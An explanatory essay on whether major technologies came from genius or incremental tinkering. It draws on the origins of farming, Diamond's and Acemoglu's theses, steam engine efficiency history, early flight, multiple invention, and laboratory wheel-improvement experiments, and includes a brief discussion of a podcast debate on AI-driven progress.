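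Farming began independently ten times in the past 11,600 years, which makes it hard to believe that it depended on one genius or one lucky accident. At that rate, it would have begun about 26 times in the previous 30,000 years, yet there is no good evidence of even one origin that lasted. There were fewer people then, but even if that had made each origin ten times less likely, we should still expect two or three, and the chance of getting none would be only about 7 or 8 percent. Something general must have changed, and a better climate is the obvious candidate.

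A sudden improvement in brains is a poor explanation for the start of farming. Farming began independently in the Americas and, as excavations at Kuk Swamp have shown, in New Guinea. The ancestors of Native Americans had separated from other peoples thousands of years before the last ice age ended, and the ancestors of New Guineans probably did so about 50,000 years ago. Unless the same improvement evolved separately on several continents at about the same time, people were already intelligent enough to farm when these populations split up. They then went tens of thousands of years without farming.

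Defenders of the minimum-intelligence argument can accept a delay of 100,000 years, because it is less than 2 percent of the time since the human line separated from the chimpanzees' six or seven million years ago. Humans could still have "roughly" the minimum if their intelligence had only just reached its present level when the ice age began. The argument would be much weaker if intelligence had stopped rising 300,000 years ago, when brains stopped getting much bigger. In either case, farming required intelligence, but intelligence doesn't explain why farming began 11,600 years ago and not 40,000 years ago. Climate explains the timing better because it changed at the right time.

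The ten cases also can't rule out chance at later stages. People invented writing independently in only a few places, and only one country industrialised without another to copy. The timing of farming also varied widely. The Jomon people of Japan lived in settled villages with plenty of pottery 11,000 years ago, but proper agriculture arrived only about 2,500 years ago, with rice from the mainland. California and Australia had no agriculture until Europeans came. Despite a general tendency towards farming, people in any one place can take thousands of years to adopt it, and that delay mattered a lot to those who later faced an army from somewhere that had started earlier.

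### Jared Diamond's continents

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond tried to explain why Europeans conquered the Americas rather than the reverse. His explanation started with the wild species each region had, and he rejected the idea that Europeans were more intelligent. Of the 56 wild grasses with the heaviest seeds, 32 grew around the Mediterranean and in the Near East. People had domesticated only 14 species of large plant-eating mammal before the twentieth century, and 13 of those came from Eurasia. The other, the ancestor of the llama and alpaca, came from the Americas, and none came from sub-Saharan Africa.

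Diamond then argues that crops spread more easily across Eurasia because it stretches mainly from east to west, so they could travel a long way while keeping the same day length and similar seasons. In the Americas and Africa, they had to cross deserts and tropics to get from one temperate region to another. Eurasian farmers therefore shared more crops, animals and inventions. They also caught diseases from the livestock they lived close to, and the survivors' descendants had some resistance that their enemies lacked. The early start led to dense populations, metal tools, writing and states.

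The claim about species may be partly circular. We call cows domesticable because somebody domesticated them, but their wild ancestor, the aurochs, was huge and dangerous. The wild grass that became maize looked unpromising too. Diamond replies that Native Americans adopted horses quickly, so they weren't unwilling to keep animals. He adds that Europeans never domesticated the zebra, despite all their experience with livestock. This is a good answer for animals, though it doesn't rule out that people could have domesticated zebras over a few thousand years.

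Diamond's account of disease has broadly held up. Martin Sikora and colleagues (2025) searched the remains of more than 1,300 ancient Eurasians for traces of microbes. They found diseases that humans catch from animals only from about 6,500 years ago onward. These diseases became most common about 5,000 years ago, well after people had begun to keep herds. Some of Diamond's examples look weaker now. The closest known relatives of smallpox infect camels and gerbils, so smallpox may not have come from cattle.

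Ola Olsson and Douglas Hibbs (2005) tested the broader thesis in *Biogeography and long-run economic development*. They found that regions with more wild plants and animals suitable for domestication started farming earlier. Countries in those regions also had higher incomes in 1997 on average, even after allowing for the quality of their governments.

Their sample had more than a hundred countries, but they had figures on wild species only for a handful of large regions, so Norway and Iraq, for example, count as equally well endowed. With so few separate cases, Europe's wealth strongly influences the result. Olsson and Christopher Paik also found in *A Western Reversal Since the Neolithic?* (2020) that the pattern reverses within Europe and the Near East, where the areas that took up farming earliest are now poorer than those that took it up later. An early start may help explain why Spain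 invaded Mexico, but not why Britain industrialised before Iraq.

Diamond's claim about axes has less support. Angela Chira, Russell Gray and Carlos Botero (2024) examined its assumptions one at a time in *Geography is not destiny*. Societies in similar environments shared more cultural traits, as Diamond would expect, but Eurasia's environments were not significantly more uniform than those of other continents. A crop spreading from Persia to China, for example, has to get past the Himalayas and the Gobi Desert.

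Richerson and colleagues' dates for the spread of maize also fit the axis theory badly. Maize took about 2,200 years to travel north from central Mexico to New Mexico, a little under a kilometre a year, which is about as fast as Near Eastern crops crossed Europe. It then needed another 2,000 years to reach the eastern United States, which is at a similar latitude to New Mexico, and it never reached the parts of California with a Mediterranean climate. Dry country seems to have slowed maize more than changes in latitude did. Diamond could still be right that Eurasia's size gave it more farmers and more inventions to exchange, but that advantage would not depend on the direction of the continent's axis.

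### Institutions after 1500

North and South Korea have similar land and climate and a shared history up to 1945, yet South Koreans are now many times richer. Geography can't explain the gap. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, argue that institutions explain most such gaps. By institutions they mean rules, such as those that decide whether a government can simply take what people earn.

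Rich countries can afford better courts, so a correlation between good institutions and wealth doesn't show which caused the other. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu and his colleagues tried to separate the two using the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in 64 former colonies. Where Europeans died quickly, few settled, and the colonisers set up governments to extract gold, crops or labour. Where they survived, they settled and demanded protection for their own property. These arrangements outlasted the empires. If the old death rates affect incomes today only through institutions, they can be used to measure how much institutions affect income. On that assumption, Acemoglu and his colleagues estimated that institutions as good as Chile's could eventually make Nigeria up to seven times richer.

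*Reversal of Fortune* (2002) reports that the former colonies that were most crowded and urban in 1500, such as Mexico and India, are now poorer than sparsely populated ones such as Canada. If soil or climate gave a fixed advantage, the same places should have stayed ahead.

David Albouy (2012) found serious problems with the death rates. For 36 of the 64 countries, Acemoglu and his colleagues had used a figure from another country, and some figures came from soldiers on campaign, who die at higher rates than soldiers in barracks. Once he corrected for these problems, the estimates became too imprecise to rely on. Acemoglu and his colleagues replied that their result holds if they cap the most extreme death rates, and the dispute continues.

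The institutional explanation itself starts with geography, because the diseases that killed Europeans, mainly malaria and yellow fever, depend on climate. Malaria may also make people poorer directly by keeping them ill. Edward Glaeser and colleagues (2004) objected that settlers brought schooling and skills as well as laws, and that the death rates can't separate the effects of these.

The reversal may also reflect migration. Areendam Chanda, Justin Cook and Louis Putterman (2014) traced where the ancestors of each country's present population lived in 1500. Canada was sparsely populated then, but most Canadians descend from people who lived elsewhere, mainly in Europe. When they compared populations by ancestry instead of by place, the reversal disappeared, and people whose ancestors came from places that were more developed in 1500 tended to be richer today. Settlers took their crops,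 skills, habits and laws with them, and these seem to have mattered more than the land they settled.

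## Did major technologies grow from tinkering that paid little at each step?

The crops and tools that settlers carried overseas came from thousands of years of small improvements, and most of the people who made them had no idea where they would lead. If technology usually develops like this, a brilliant individual may not be able to speed it up much.

The argument depends on low-payoff steps, which bring their makers little but are needed for larger gains later. If a machine needs twenty improvements that each make it 10 percent better, all twenty together make it about 6.7 times as good (1.1²⁰). But whoever makes any one of them gains at most 10 percent, and usually has to share that with customers and imitators. If nobody can foresee the finished machine, the first improvement has to come from someone who wants that 10 percent or stumbles on it while doing something else. Progress then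 depends mainly on how many people are trying things.

This fits the history of wheat much better than that of the steam engine, and it hardly fits the atomic bomb at all.

### Wheat that stays on the stalk

Wild wheat and barley scatter their own seed. *Grain Disarticulation in Wild Wheat and Barley* explains that as an ear ripens and dries, its central stem becomes brittle and snaps, and the grains gradually fall to the ground. Occasionally a mutation produces a plant whose ear stays whole, but in the wild such a plant leaves few descendants because its seeds stay on the stalk.

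Farming gave the advantage to the tough plants. People who cut ripe ears with a sickle lost a lot of grain from the brittle plants but brought home nearly all of it from the tough ones. If they sowed part of the harvest, the next field had slightly more tough plants than the last. Nobody had to notice this or intend it. Eventually almost every plant held on to its ripe grain, so farmers lost less of it but had to do the extra work of threshing.

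Archaeologists can trace the change from brittle to tough ears because a brittle ear leaves a smooth scar where it breaks, while a tough ear leaves a rough one. *Developmental plasticity under human management* (title shortened) counts these scars at successive early farming sites in the southern Levant. According to *On the Origins and Dissemination of Domesticated Sorghum and Pearl Millet*, tough ears and bigger grains evolved in Near Eastern wheat and barley over 3,000 to 4,000 years, beginning in the tenth millennium BC. *Rice Domestication Revealed by Reduced Shattering of Archaeological rice* gives at least two or three millennia for wheat and barley, and finds that rice changed in a similar way.

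This is surprisingly slow. Wheat and barley mostly pollinate themselves, so we can roughly treat tough and brittle plants as separate lines. If the ratio of tough to brittle plants grows by a fraction a each year, the time tough plants need to go from a share p₀ to a share p is

t = [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))] / ln(1 + a).

The numerator is 18.4 if tough plants go from one in a million to 99 percent of the field. If harvesters bring home twice as large a share of the tough plants' grain as of the other plants' grain, a is 1 and the change takes 18.4/0.69, or about 27 years. With a 10 percent advantage, it takes about 190 years. For it to take 3,000 years, the advantage would have to be only about 0.6 percent a year.

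Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies (1990), who experimented with harvesting wild wheat by early methods, also estimated that domestication could take 20 to 200 years. Early farmers must therefore have done things that nearly cancelled the selection. They may have picked ears before they were ripe enough to break, or knocked loose grain into baskets, which favours brittle plants. After a bad year they may have fetched new seed from the wild. An advantage of 0.6 percent was far too small for a farmer to see, so this step brought extremely little benefit.

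*When half is more than the whole* challenges the slow timetable, warning against reading too much into the proportions of brittle and tough remains. Some wild barley has rough scars, as domesticated barley does, and a village that grew domesticated wheat might have kept gathering wild wheat nearby. A mixture that lasted for 3,000 years could then reflect how slowly people gave up wild food, even if they had domesticated the crop quickly.

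### From Savery's pump to the Cornish engine

The steam engine took much less time. We know a good deal about how it improved because mine owners cared about their coal bills. Engineers measured an engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot with a bushel of coal (about 84 pounds at Newcastle).

Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698. It filled an iron vessel with steam, then cooled the vessel so that the steam condensed and left a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure pushed water up into the vessel, and fresh steam drove it higher. Nuvolari (2004), in *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, explains that suction could lift water only 20 to 30 feet, and that steam could push it only about as far again because nobody could yet build boilers that held high pressure safely. The pump was therefore little use in a deep mine, and most of its customers wanted water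 for fountains, large buildings or waterwheels.

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, and John Calley, a plumber, built an engine that worked much better. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The piston pulled down one end of a large beam, and the other end lifted the pump rods. Local craftsmen could make most of the parts. The engine burned an enormous amount of coal, but that hardly mattered at a coal mine, where coal was plentiful.

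For the next half century its builders made mostly small changes, such as cheaper iron cylinders. They learned the right proportions for the parts by trial and error, and going far beyond what they had already tried was risky. In 1728 Marten Triewald, who had already built several engines in England, installed one with an unusually large 36-inch cylinder at a Swedish mine. It kept breaking down because its parts were badly proportioned, and the mine dismantled it in 1734.

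Progress sped up when the engineer John Smeaton tested engines systematically. He surveyed those near Newcastle in 1769, then built an experimental engine at his home and changed one part at a time. His improved engine of 1772 did almost 9.5 million foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal, compared with an average of 5.6 million in the survey. James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, then roughly doubled Smeaton's result by condensing the steam in a separate vessel.

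The table converts duty into more familiar units with a rule that Nuvolari quotes. If an engine has a duty of n million, it turns about 0.15n percent of the coal's heat into work and burns about 170/n pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour.

| Engine | Duty (millions) | Heat turned into work | Coal per horsepower per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engines near Newcastle, 1769 | 5.6 | 0.8% | 30 lb |
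| Smeaton's engine, 1772 | 9.5 | 1.4% | 18 lb |
| Watt's early pumping engines | 18 | 2.7% | 9 lb |
| Watt's established design | 26 | 3.9% | 6.5 lb |
| Average Cornish engine, early 1840s | about 60 | 9% | 3 lb |
| Best marine engines, about 1890 | about 113 | 17% | 1.5 lb |

Engines in everyday use could perform below these figures. *The Cornish Pumping Engine*, a nineteenth-century treatise, reports that seventeen of Watt's engines averaged 19.6 million in 1793.

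Watt's improvement paid well. The tin and copper mines of Cornwall had to bring in coal by sea, and Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged them a third of what they saved on fuel. Replacing an engine that had a duty of 7 million with one that had a duty of 26 million cuts coal use by 73 percent. The partners would then receive about 24 percent of the old coal bill every year, and the mine would save about 49 percent. Parliament extended Watt's patent to 1800, and the partners used it to stop rivals such as Jonathan Hornblower, who had built a two-cylinder engine.

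The Cornish engines that followed are a better example of small steps. In 1811 a group of mine managers began to publish monthly reports on the design and duty of each engine, so that engineers could compete and copy one another. The next year Richard Trevithick, who later died poor, built a high-pressure engine and didn't patent it. Average duty rose from a little under 20 million to about 60 million in some thirty years, or less than 4 percent a year. Most of the engineers responsible gave their improvements away.

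### What science contributed

Newcomen's engine relied on atmospheric pressure, which nobody could have discovered by watching water boil. Evangelista Torricelli showed in the 1640s that air has weight. In the 1660s the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens persuaded the French government to fund research on vacuums, gunpowder and steam. His assistant Denis Papin later made a small cylinder in which condensing steam let the atmosphere push a piston down. The device couldn't repeat the movement by itself, so it had no practical use, but Nuvolari considers it the basic model for the engines that followed.

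Papin's cylinder brought little practical benefit, but he built it because he was investigating how nature worked. Nobody knows whether Newcomen had heard of Papin. If he hadn't, he must have learned about atmospheric pressure elsewhere or rediscovered it himself, because a tinkerer with no idea of it would have had little reason to cool a cylinder he had just heated.

Watt's invention owed even more to reasoning. While repairing a model of a Newcomen engine, he noticed how much steam it wasted because each jet of cold water chilled the cylinder. At first he tried adjustments such as making the cylinder out of wood or using less cold water, but with less water the engine lost power. Water boils at a lower temperature in a vacuum, so in a hot cylinder some of the injected water turned to steam and spoiled the vacuum. He needed a hot cylinder to save fuel and a cold one to get full power, and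 no adjustment to Newcomen's design could provide both. In May 1765 he realised that the steam could condense in a second vessel that stayed cold while the cylinder stayed hot.

He then needed eleven years to get full-sized engines working. They required more accurate valves and cylinders than most workshops could make, until John Wilkinson built a better machine for boring cylinders in 1774.

The theory that explained all this came later. In 1824 Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, worked out what limits the efficiency of any engine that runs on heat. In modern terms, if T₁ is the temperature of the steam and T₀ that of the condenser, both in degrees above absolute zero (−273°C), then

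greatest possible efficiency = (T₁ − T₀)/T₁.

With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, an engine can turn at most 60/373, or 16 percent, of its heat into work. With high-pressure steam at 190°C, the limit is 150/463, or 32 percent. Watt didn't know this. He thought a perfect engine would use steam at atmospheric pressure, and he distrusted high pressure.

Engineers ignored Carnot for decades, and some wasted years on wrong theories. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) describes how Arthur Woolf, another builder of two-cylinder engines, assumed that steam at 20 pounds per square inch would expand to twenty times its volume before its pressure fell to that of the air, so he made one cylinder far too small. When the engine failed, he looked for a leak that didn't exist. He eventually got the design to work by trial and error, but gave it up after 1824 because simpler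 engines had overtaken it. In the 1850s William Rankine, a professor in Glasgow, taught the new science of heat to local engineers. One of them, John Elder, revived the two-cylinder engine for ships and cut coal use by a quarter.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, has long argued that science deserves more credit for the Industrial Revolution. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he accepts that people can use a technique without knowing why it works, but he thinks improvements then tend to stop because nobody can tell which changes are worth trying. Woolf's wasted years support this view. The Cornish engineers' success is harder for it to explain, since they tripled the efficiency of their engines without a correct theory of heat. But they had careful public measurements, which Mokyr also counts as useful knowledge.

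### The argument about roadmaps

In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an April 2025 podcast episode, Patel applied this history to the prediction that superintelligent machines will transform technology within a few years. He said that Newcomen and Watt were just messing around, and that nobody had drawn up a roadmap to the Industrial Revolution and worked backwards to the steam engine. Inventions also depend on progress in unrelated fields. Modern AI, for example, runs on chips that improved because people wanted better video games.

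His guests, Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander, had just published a forecast of rapid progress called *AI 2027*, and both disagreed with him. Kokotajlo accused him of cherry-picking. He said that if progress came mostly from lucky accidents, the biggest AI companies should have advanced fastest, because they could run the most experiments. Instead, he argued, small companies with a clear vision and a few excellent researchers had repeatedly beaten them.

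This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because we hear about the small companies that succeeded and forget those whose vision failed. OpenAI, one of Kokotajlo's examples, also built its language models on the transformer, a design that Google researchers had published. The big company's wide-ranging experiments helped the small one succeed.

Alexander made a better point, that luck isn't spread evenly. Accidental discoveries usually happen to very clever people who have worked on something related for years, so intelligence and good equipment give researchers more "lottery tickets". His example was Ozempic, which he said came from studying the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard. The venom actually led to an earlier drug of the same type, but someone still had to think lizard venom was worth studying. Researchers also differ in what he called taste, the ability to guess which of a thousand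 possible experiments is likely to teach them something.

Patel is right that nobody in 1712 was planning for railways, but the people who developed the steam engine could see about one step ahead, and customers were waiting at each step. Newcomen wanted to drain mines and Watt wanted to save steam, and both knew when they had succeeded. In 1781 Boulton wrote to Watt that people in London, Manchester and Birmingham were "Steam Mill Mad", and urged him to patent ways of making the engine turn a wheel.

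### Flight and the atomic bomb

Patel also said that the Wright brothers seemed to be just experimenting with aeroplanes, but their experiments followed a plan. They decided early on that a flying machine needed wings to lift it, an engine to drive it and a way for the pilot to control it, and they used gliders to work on the wings and controls before they built an engine.

Their glider of 1901 produced much less lift than published figures predicted. Engineers at the time calculated lift as

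lift = k × wing area × speed² × a number for the shape and angle of the wing,

and took k to be 0.005, a value they credited to the same John Smeaton who had tested steam engines. The Wrights' own flights pointed to about 0.0033, which by itself cuts the predicted lift by a third. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box six feet long with a fan at one end, and tested up to 200 small model wings in about two months. The glider they designed from the results flew well in 1902, and they made the first powered flights in December 1903. Their rival Samuel Langley had far more money and a better engine, but his machine had crashed into the Potomac River nine days earlier with his assistant Charles Manly at the controls.

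The Wright brothers drew on a great deal of earlier work, including petrol engines and the records of earlier glider pilots. But they advanced faster than better-funded rivals because they found out which of their assumptions was wrong. They tested small model wings in a wind tunnel, which took minutes and avoided the labour of building a glider and the danger of flying it.

The atomic bomb is an even clearer case of people working towards an end they could foresee. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily. This was far too low, as the Hiroshima bomb contained around 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, but their calculation helped to persuade governments that a bomb was possible. The United States then spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project. A partly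 built bomb is useless, so tinkerers who needed a return from each step would never have finished one, but theory gave people a reason to fund all the steps in advance.

The Manhattan Project's scientists couldn't work out from theory the best way to make fissile material, so they built several kinds of plant at once. Most of the workers were building and running factories, which Grace gives as a large part of the reason John von Neumann's arrival didn't quickly finish the job. Von Neumann made an important contribution to the design of the plutonium bomb, but the plutonium still had to be manufactured. Grace allows that the project might have taken twice as much work without certain people. She suspects they were mostly managers, though management presumably takes intelligence too.

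### Inventions that several people made at once

If inventions depend mainly on what people already know, different people should often arrive at the same one. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist, and doesn't depend on any single inventor. Brian Potter's essay *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* gives the example of Alexander Graham Bell, who filed his telephone patent a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray. In 1782 James Watt complained to Boulton that nature seemed to put the same ideas into several people's heads at once.

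According to the biographical article *William Fielding Ogburn*, Ogburn thought that mental ability was nearly constant and that the stock of earlier inventions mattered more. If ability is constant, it can't explain why people invent more in one century than in another. But an increase in ability could still make a large difference.

Ogburn and Thomas's list also has problems. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that many entries put different inventions under one name. *Progression of the Inevitable* quotes Ogburn and Thomas as saying that five men, including Claude de Jouffroy and Robert Fulton, each have a claim to the steamboat. Jouffroy's boat ran in 1783 and Fulton's in 1807, so Fulton could learn from other people's attempts.

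Even real cases of simultaneous invention don't show that an invention was inevitable, because lists of them leave out anything that people could have invented but didn't. Kelly (2010) cites 1,546 parallel discoveries collected by Simonton, the psychologist who estimated the presidents' IQs, as evidence that inventors are interchangeable. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price had already shown in 1963 that luck could produce a similar pattern. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, two or more people would reach for the same apple in 264 cases, which would look like a lot of simultaneous invention, even though nobody would touch 368 of the apples.

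Price's model also gives a rough estimate of the benefit of Alexander's extra lottery tickets. If each person were able enough to make two attempts instead of one, the number of apples picked would rise from 632 to about 865, so doubling the attempts would produce 37 percent more inventions. The gain would be larger if better judgement helped people find apples that nobody else was reaching for.

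The sociologist Robert Merton accepted in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people are working on the problem. But he still thought genius mattered. He and a colleague went through the papers of Lord Kelvin, one of the founders of the science of heat, and found at least 32 discoveries that about 30 other scientists, between them, had also made. Without Kelvin, other scientists would probably have made the same discoveries, but some would have come later.

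Watt's condenser may be a similar case. In 1787 William Symington patented an engine that condensed its steam in a separate part of the cylinder. In a test at a Scottish lead mine in 1791, its duty was 16.6 million, about three quarters that of a Watt engine of the same size. So others could come close to Watt's result, though Symington already knew what Watt had done. Before Watt, people had built Newcomen engines for half a century without solving the problem.

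### How much faster could it have gone?

Tinkering was enough to produce domesticated wheat and a working steam engine, but better thinking might have produced them much sooner. We can test this by looking for useful steps that people could have taken long before anyone did.

Selective breeding is a good candidate. In the eighteenth century Robert Bakewell, an English farmer, began measuring his sheep carefully. He kept joints of meat from earlier animals in jars for comparison, and judged the rams he hired out by their offspring. In *Origins of Innovation*, Gwern asks why farmers took thousands of years to do this, since it requires no mathematics, chemicals or machines. Many farmers did the opposite, selling or eating their best animals and breeding from the rest. Scholars' advice was little better. Plato recommended breeding from the best animals but insisted that they also be in their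 prime, and Roman writers advised starving cows before mating.

Part of the answer is that each step paid so little. Suppose the weights of sheep in a flock have a standard deviation of 10 percent, and 30 percent of the variation is inherited. The heaviest tenth of the rams will be about 17.5 percent above average. If a farmer breeds from these rams and doesn't select the ewes, the next generation will be heavier by

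0.3 × 17.5/2 ≈ 2.6 percent.

One wet summer could hide the small weight gain from a single generation of breeding, but after ten generations, or about thirty years, the sheep would be almost 30 percent heavier. Only a farmer who kept good records, owned a large flock and believed that animals could go on improving would be likely to persist that long.

Bakewell himself may not have achieved much. The historian Nicholas Russell, whose book Gwern was reviewing, suspects that good food and clever publicity explain most of Bakewell's success. Gwern thinks the genetic gains were probably large, but Bakewell left no records to settle the matter. Later breeders certainly succeeded. An English dairy cow once gave less than 300 gallons of milk a year, and a modern one gives about 2,300.

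The first farmers could in principle have done something similar with barley, in which a single mutation can make the ear tough. A tough ear would still have been standing a week after the others had fallen apart. If someone had saved one such ear with 20 grains, planted them away from the rest, and harvested 20 grains for each one sown, the fourth harvest would have produced 3.2 million grains, enough to sow about a hectare. The process could have taken five years instead of the 3,000 it may have taken.

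But they would first have had to know that the seed of a tough plant grows into tough plants, and that breeding from it was worth years of trouble. Gwern quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, whose father taught farming in central Africa in the 1940s and found it very hard to persuade people to plant their best seed instead of eating it. People probably didn't lack raw intelligence, either. Aristotle and Plato both thought about heredity and got it badly wrong, whereas Bakewell had no special training. Gwern gives much of the credit to an "improving attitude", the habit of asking whether some other way would work better than the traditional one. People can teach this habit, so it counts as accumulated knowledge.

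The steam engine gives a rough idea of how much time better thinking could have saved. Newcomen's engine appeared in 1712, Watt thought of the separate condenser in 1765, and his full-sized engines were running in 1776. If someone had thought of the condenser in 1712, the 64 years between Newcomen's engine and Watt's would have shrunk to about eleven. It might have taken longer, because workshops in 1712 were worse at making accurate cylinders. Smeaton's improvements might also have come sooner, since testing one part at a time didn't require a new theory or many new tools.

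Kokotajlo and Patel discussed a more extreme version of this in their podcast. They imagined sending people back to the Roman Empire who knew roughly what an industrial revolution involved but had never built an engine. Without such people, the industrial revolution took about 2,000 years to arrive, and Kokotajlo wondered whether they could start one in 200, or even 20. Patel thought knowing how history went would be more useful there than superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligence could work out the general plan for itself and would also learn more from each attempt.

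Designing the steam engine may have been easier than building it. Newcomen copied his copper boilers from breweries and relied on people who knew how to cast and bore cannon. The Romans had piston pumps and a toy that spun by steam, but no cannon founders. Someone who brought them perfect drawings of Newcomen's engine would have had to train founders first.

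## Can technology improve without anyone understanding it?

Metal founders in Newcomen's day could cast a reliable cannon without any theory of metals. They had learned how from older founders, who had kept the methods that worked. Many anthropologists think people developed most early tools this way, by tinkering and copying. If they are right, a cleverer people wouldn't necessarily have had better bows. Other researchers think humans have good bows because humans are unusually good at working out cause and effect.

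Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* calls these the "cultural niche" and "cognitive niche" hypotheses. It is hard to decide between them from historical evidence. The Cornish engineers improved their steam engines without a correct theory of heat, but they were skilled mechanics who must have understood a good deal, and we have no record of what the first bow-makers were thinking. So researchers have tried to watch a technology improve in a laboratory, using a handful of students in place of successive generations.

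### The wheel on the rails

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment in which students in Lille tried to make a wheel roll faster down a pair of sloping rails about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, and each spoke carried a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which gives 20,736 possible arrangements. A student chose an arrangement on a computer, an experimenter set the weights to match, and a timer measured how long the wheel took to descend.

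The wheel spins more easily if its weights are close to the axle. It also gets a better start if its centre of mass is above the axle and towards the downhill side, but that means moving the top or downhill weight outwards, so the fastest wheel is a compromise.

Students worked in chains of five, and each had five tries. Everyone after the first student in a chain could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Students earned money partly for their own wheels and partly for the next student's, which gave them a reason to pass on something useful.

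Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth. That cut the descent from about 29 seconds to 25. The best possible speed was about 154 metres per hour, so the improvement closed roughly 70 percent of the gap between the first students' average and the maximum.

After their five tries, the students took a test in which they saw ten pairs of wheels and had to say which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Guessing would have given 3.33 right answers on average. The first students in the chains averaged 4.60 and the fifth averaged 4.47, so the students' understanding hadn't improved even though the wheels had improved a lot.

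In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a theory of up to 340 characters about what made the wheel fast. Speed rose about as much as before. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about keeping the weights close to the axle, 17 one about the centre of mass, and only 6 one that covered both. The other 18 received something irrelevant. Students who inherited half of the right theory did better on that half of the test and worse on the other, probably because the theory narrowed what they tried. For example, a student who built only balanced wheels would not learn how an unbalanced one behaves.

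### Did the students really understand nothing?

Most of the students' wheels were either balanced or had a centre of mass above the axle and towards the downhill side, which is where the faster wheels are. CNRS's *It is not necessary to understand a technology in order to improve* (2019), a press release from the French research agency, therefore goes too far in describing their arrangements as "more or less random". Olivier Morin, a researcher who wasn't involved, told Scientific American that "learners do not tinker at random to produce pointless techniques". Derex and his colleagues accept that intelligence plays some part. The students had poor theories but fairly good hunches, and without them they would presumably have needed more than five generations.

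François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, suspected that the test was at fault. He explains in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that "no difference" was always a wrong answer. A student who expected the three answers to be equally common might choose it about three times in ten, and lose those points however well they understood the wheel. Osiurak's team built a copy of the apparatus, wrote longer tests without that option, and added a control group who had never used the wheel. In their chains, understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

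The Lyon team then made copying harder by giving students incomplete or degraded information about the previous wheel (*Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, 2022). The wheels still got faster, different students' arrangements became more alike, and understanding rose again. If people could only copy, the gaps should have got worse with each generation. Osiurak thinks people reconstruct what they haven't been shown by using what he calls technical reasoning, a mostly wordless grasp of how physical things behave. A 2025 brain-scanning study, *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others*, found that people also use the brain areas involved in such reasoning when they watch somebody make a tool. Copying a tool may therefore involve some reasoning about it, though a scan can't show how much the reasoning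 contributes.

A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), tried to settle the question with 90 participants in Gothenburg. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, they report that wheels again got faster and that scores on the ten-pair test were unrelated to speed, even without the "no difference" option. But the theories that participants wrote for their successors, which the researchers graded from 0 to 4, improved by about 0.4 points a generation over the first four generations. People who built faster wheels also wrote better theories. The researchers concluded that the test measured the wrong skill, since participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

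These grades may overstate how much the participants understood, because they had read the previous person's theory and could repeat the good parts. The wheels improved in all three cities, but whether understanding improved too depended on how the researchers measured it. Even if a perfect measure showed speed and understanding rising together, it wouldn't show which caused the other. Better understanding could have produced faster wheels, or people who inherited faster wheels could have had better examples to learn from.

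### Taking away anything to reason about

To avoid this problem, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, put 900 people into chains of five and gave them one of three computer tasks. Some adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others moved four sliders, with no mention of a wheel, and earned whatever the wheel would have earned with its weights in those positions. For the rest, the researchers shuffled the payoffs at random among the 20,736 settings. The payoff for one setting then gave no clue about any other, so even a highly intelligent person could only guess.

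Payoffs rose across the generations in every group, including the one with shuffled payoffs. In that group they rose by about 1.3 pence a generation in the first experiment and 1.0 pence in the second, out of a possible 40 pence a try. People could repeat the better of the two settings they inherited and use their other tries to test new ones. When a new setting paid more, the next person could copy it. Technology can therefore improve without anyone understanding it.

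Technology improved faster in these experiments when there was something to understand. In the first, people whose sliders followed the wheel's physics earned about 11 pence a try more than people with shuffled payoffs. Much of that advantage came from beginners' habit of setting all the sliders to the same position, which happens to make a decent wheel. For the second experiment, the researchers made one weight heavier and asked for the slowest wheel that would still roll, so that this habit no longer helped. The advantage fell to 3.9 pence a try, about as much as the chains with shuffled payoffs gained in four generations.

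Most of this advantage came in the first three generations. A rough idea of which way to move the sliders was enough to get from a bad setting to a fairly good one. In the second experiment, the best settings were among others that kept the wheel from rolling at all, and finding them required a more exact theory than anyone had. Saral and colleagues think that progress at this stage depends mainly on lucky finds, and therefore on how many people are looking.

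People who could see the wheel did no better than people who saw only sliders. This counts somewhat against Osiurak's idea that reasoning about physical objects plays a special role, since general causal reasoning seems to have worked just as well. The result is still good evidence that reasoning of some kind plays a part, and it comes partly from Derex, whose first experiment had seemed to show that reasoning was unnecessary.

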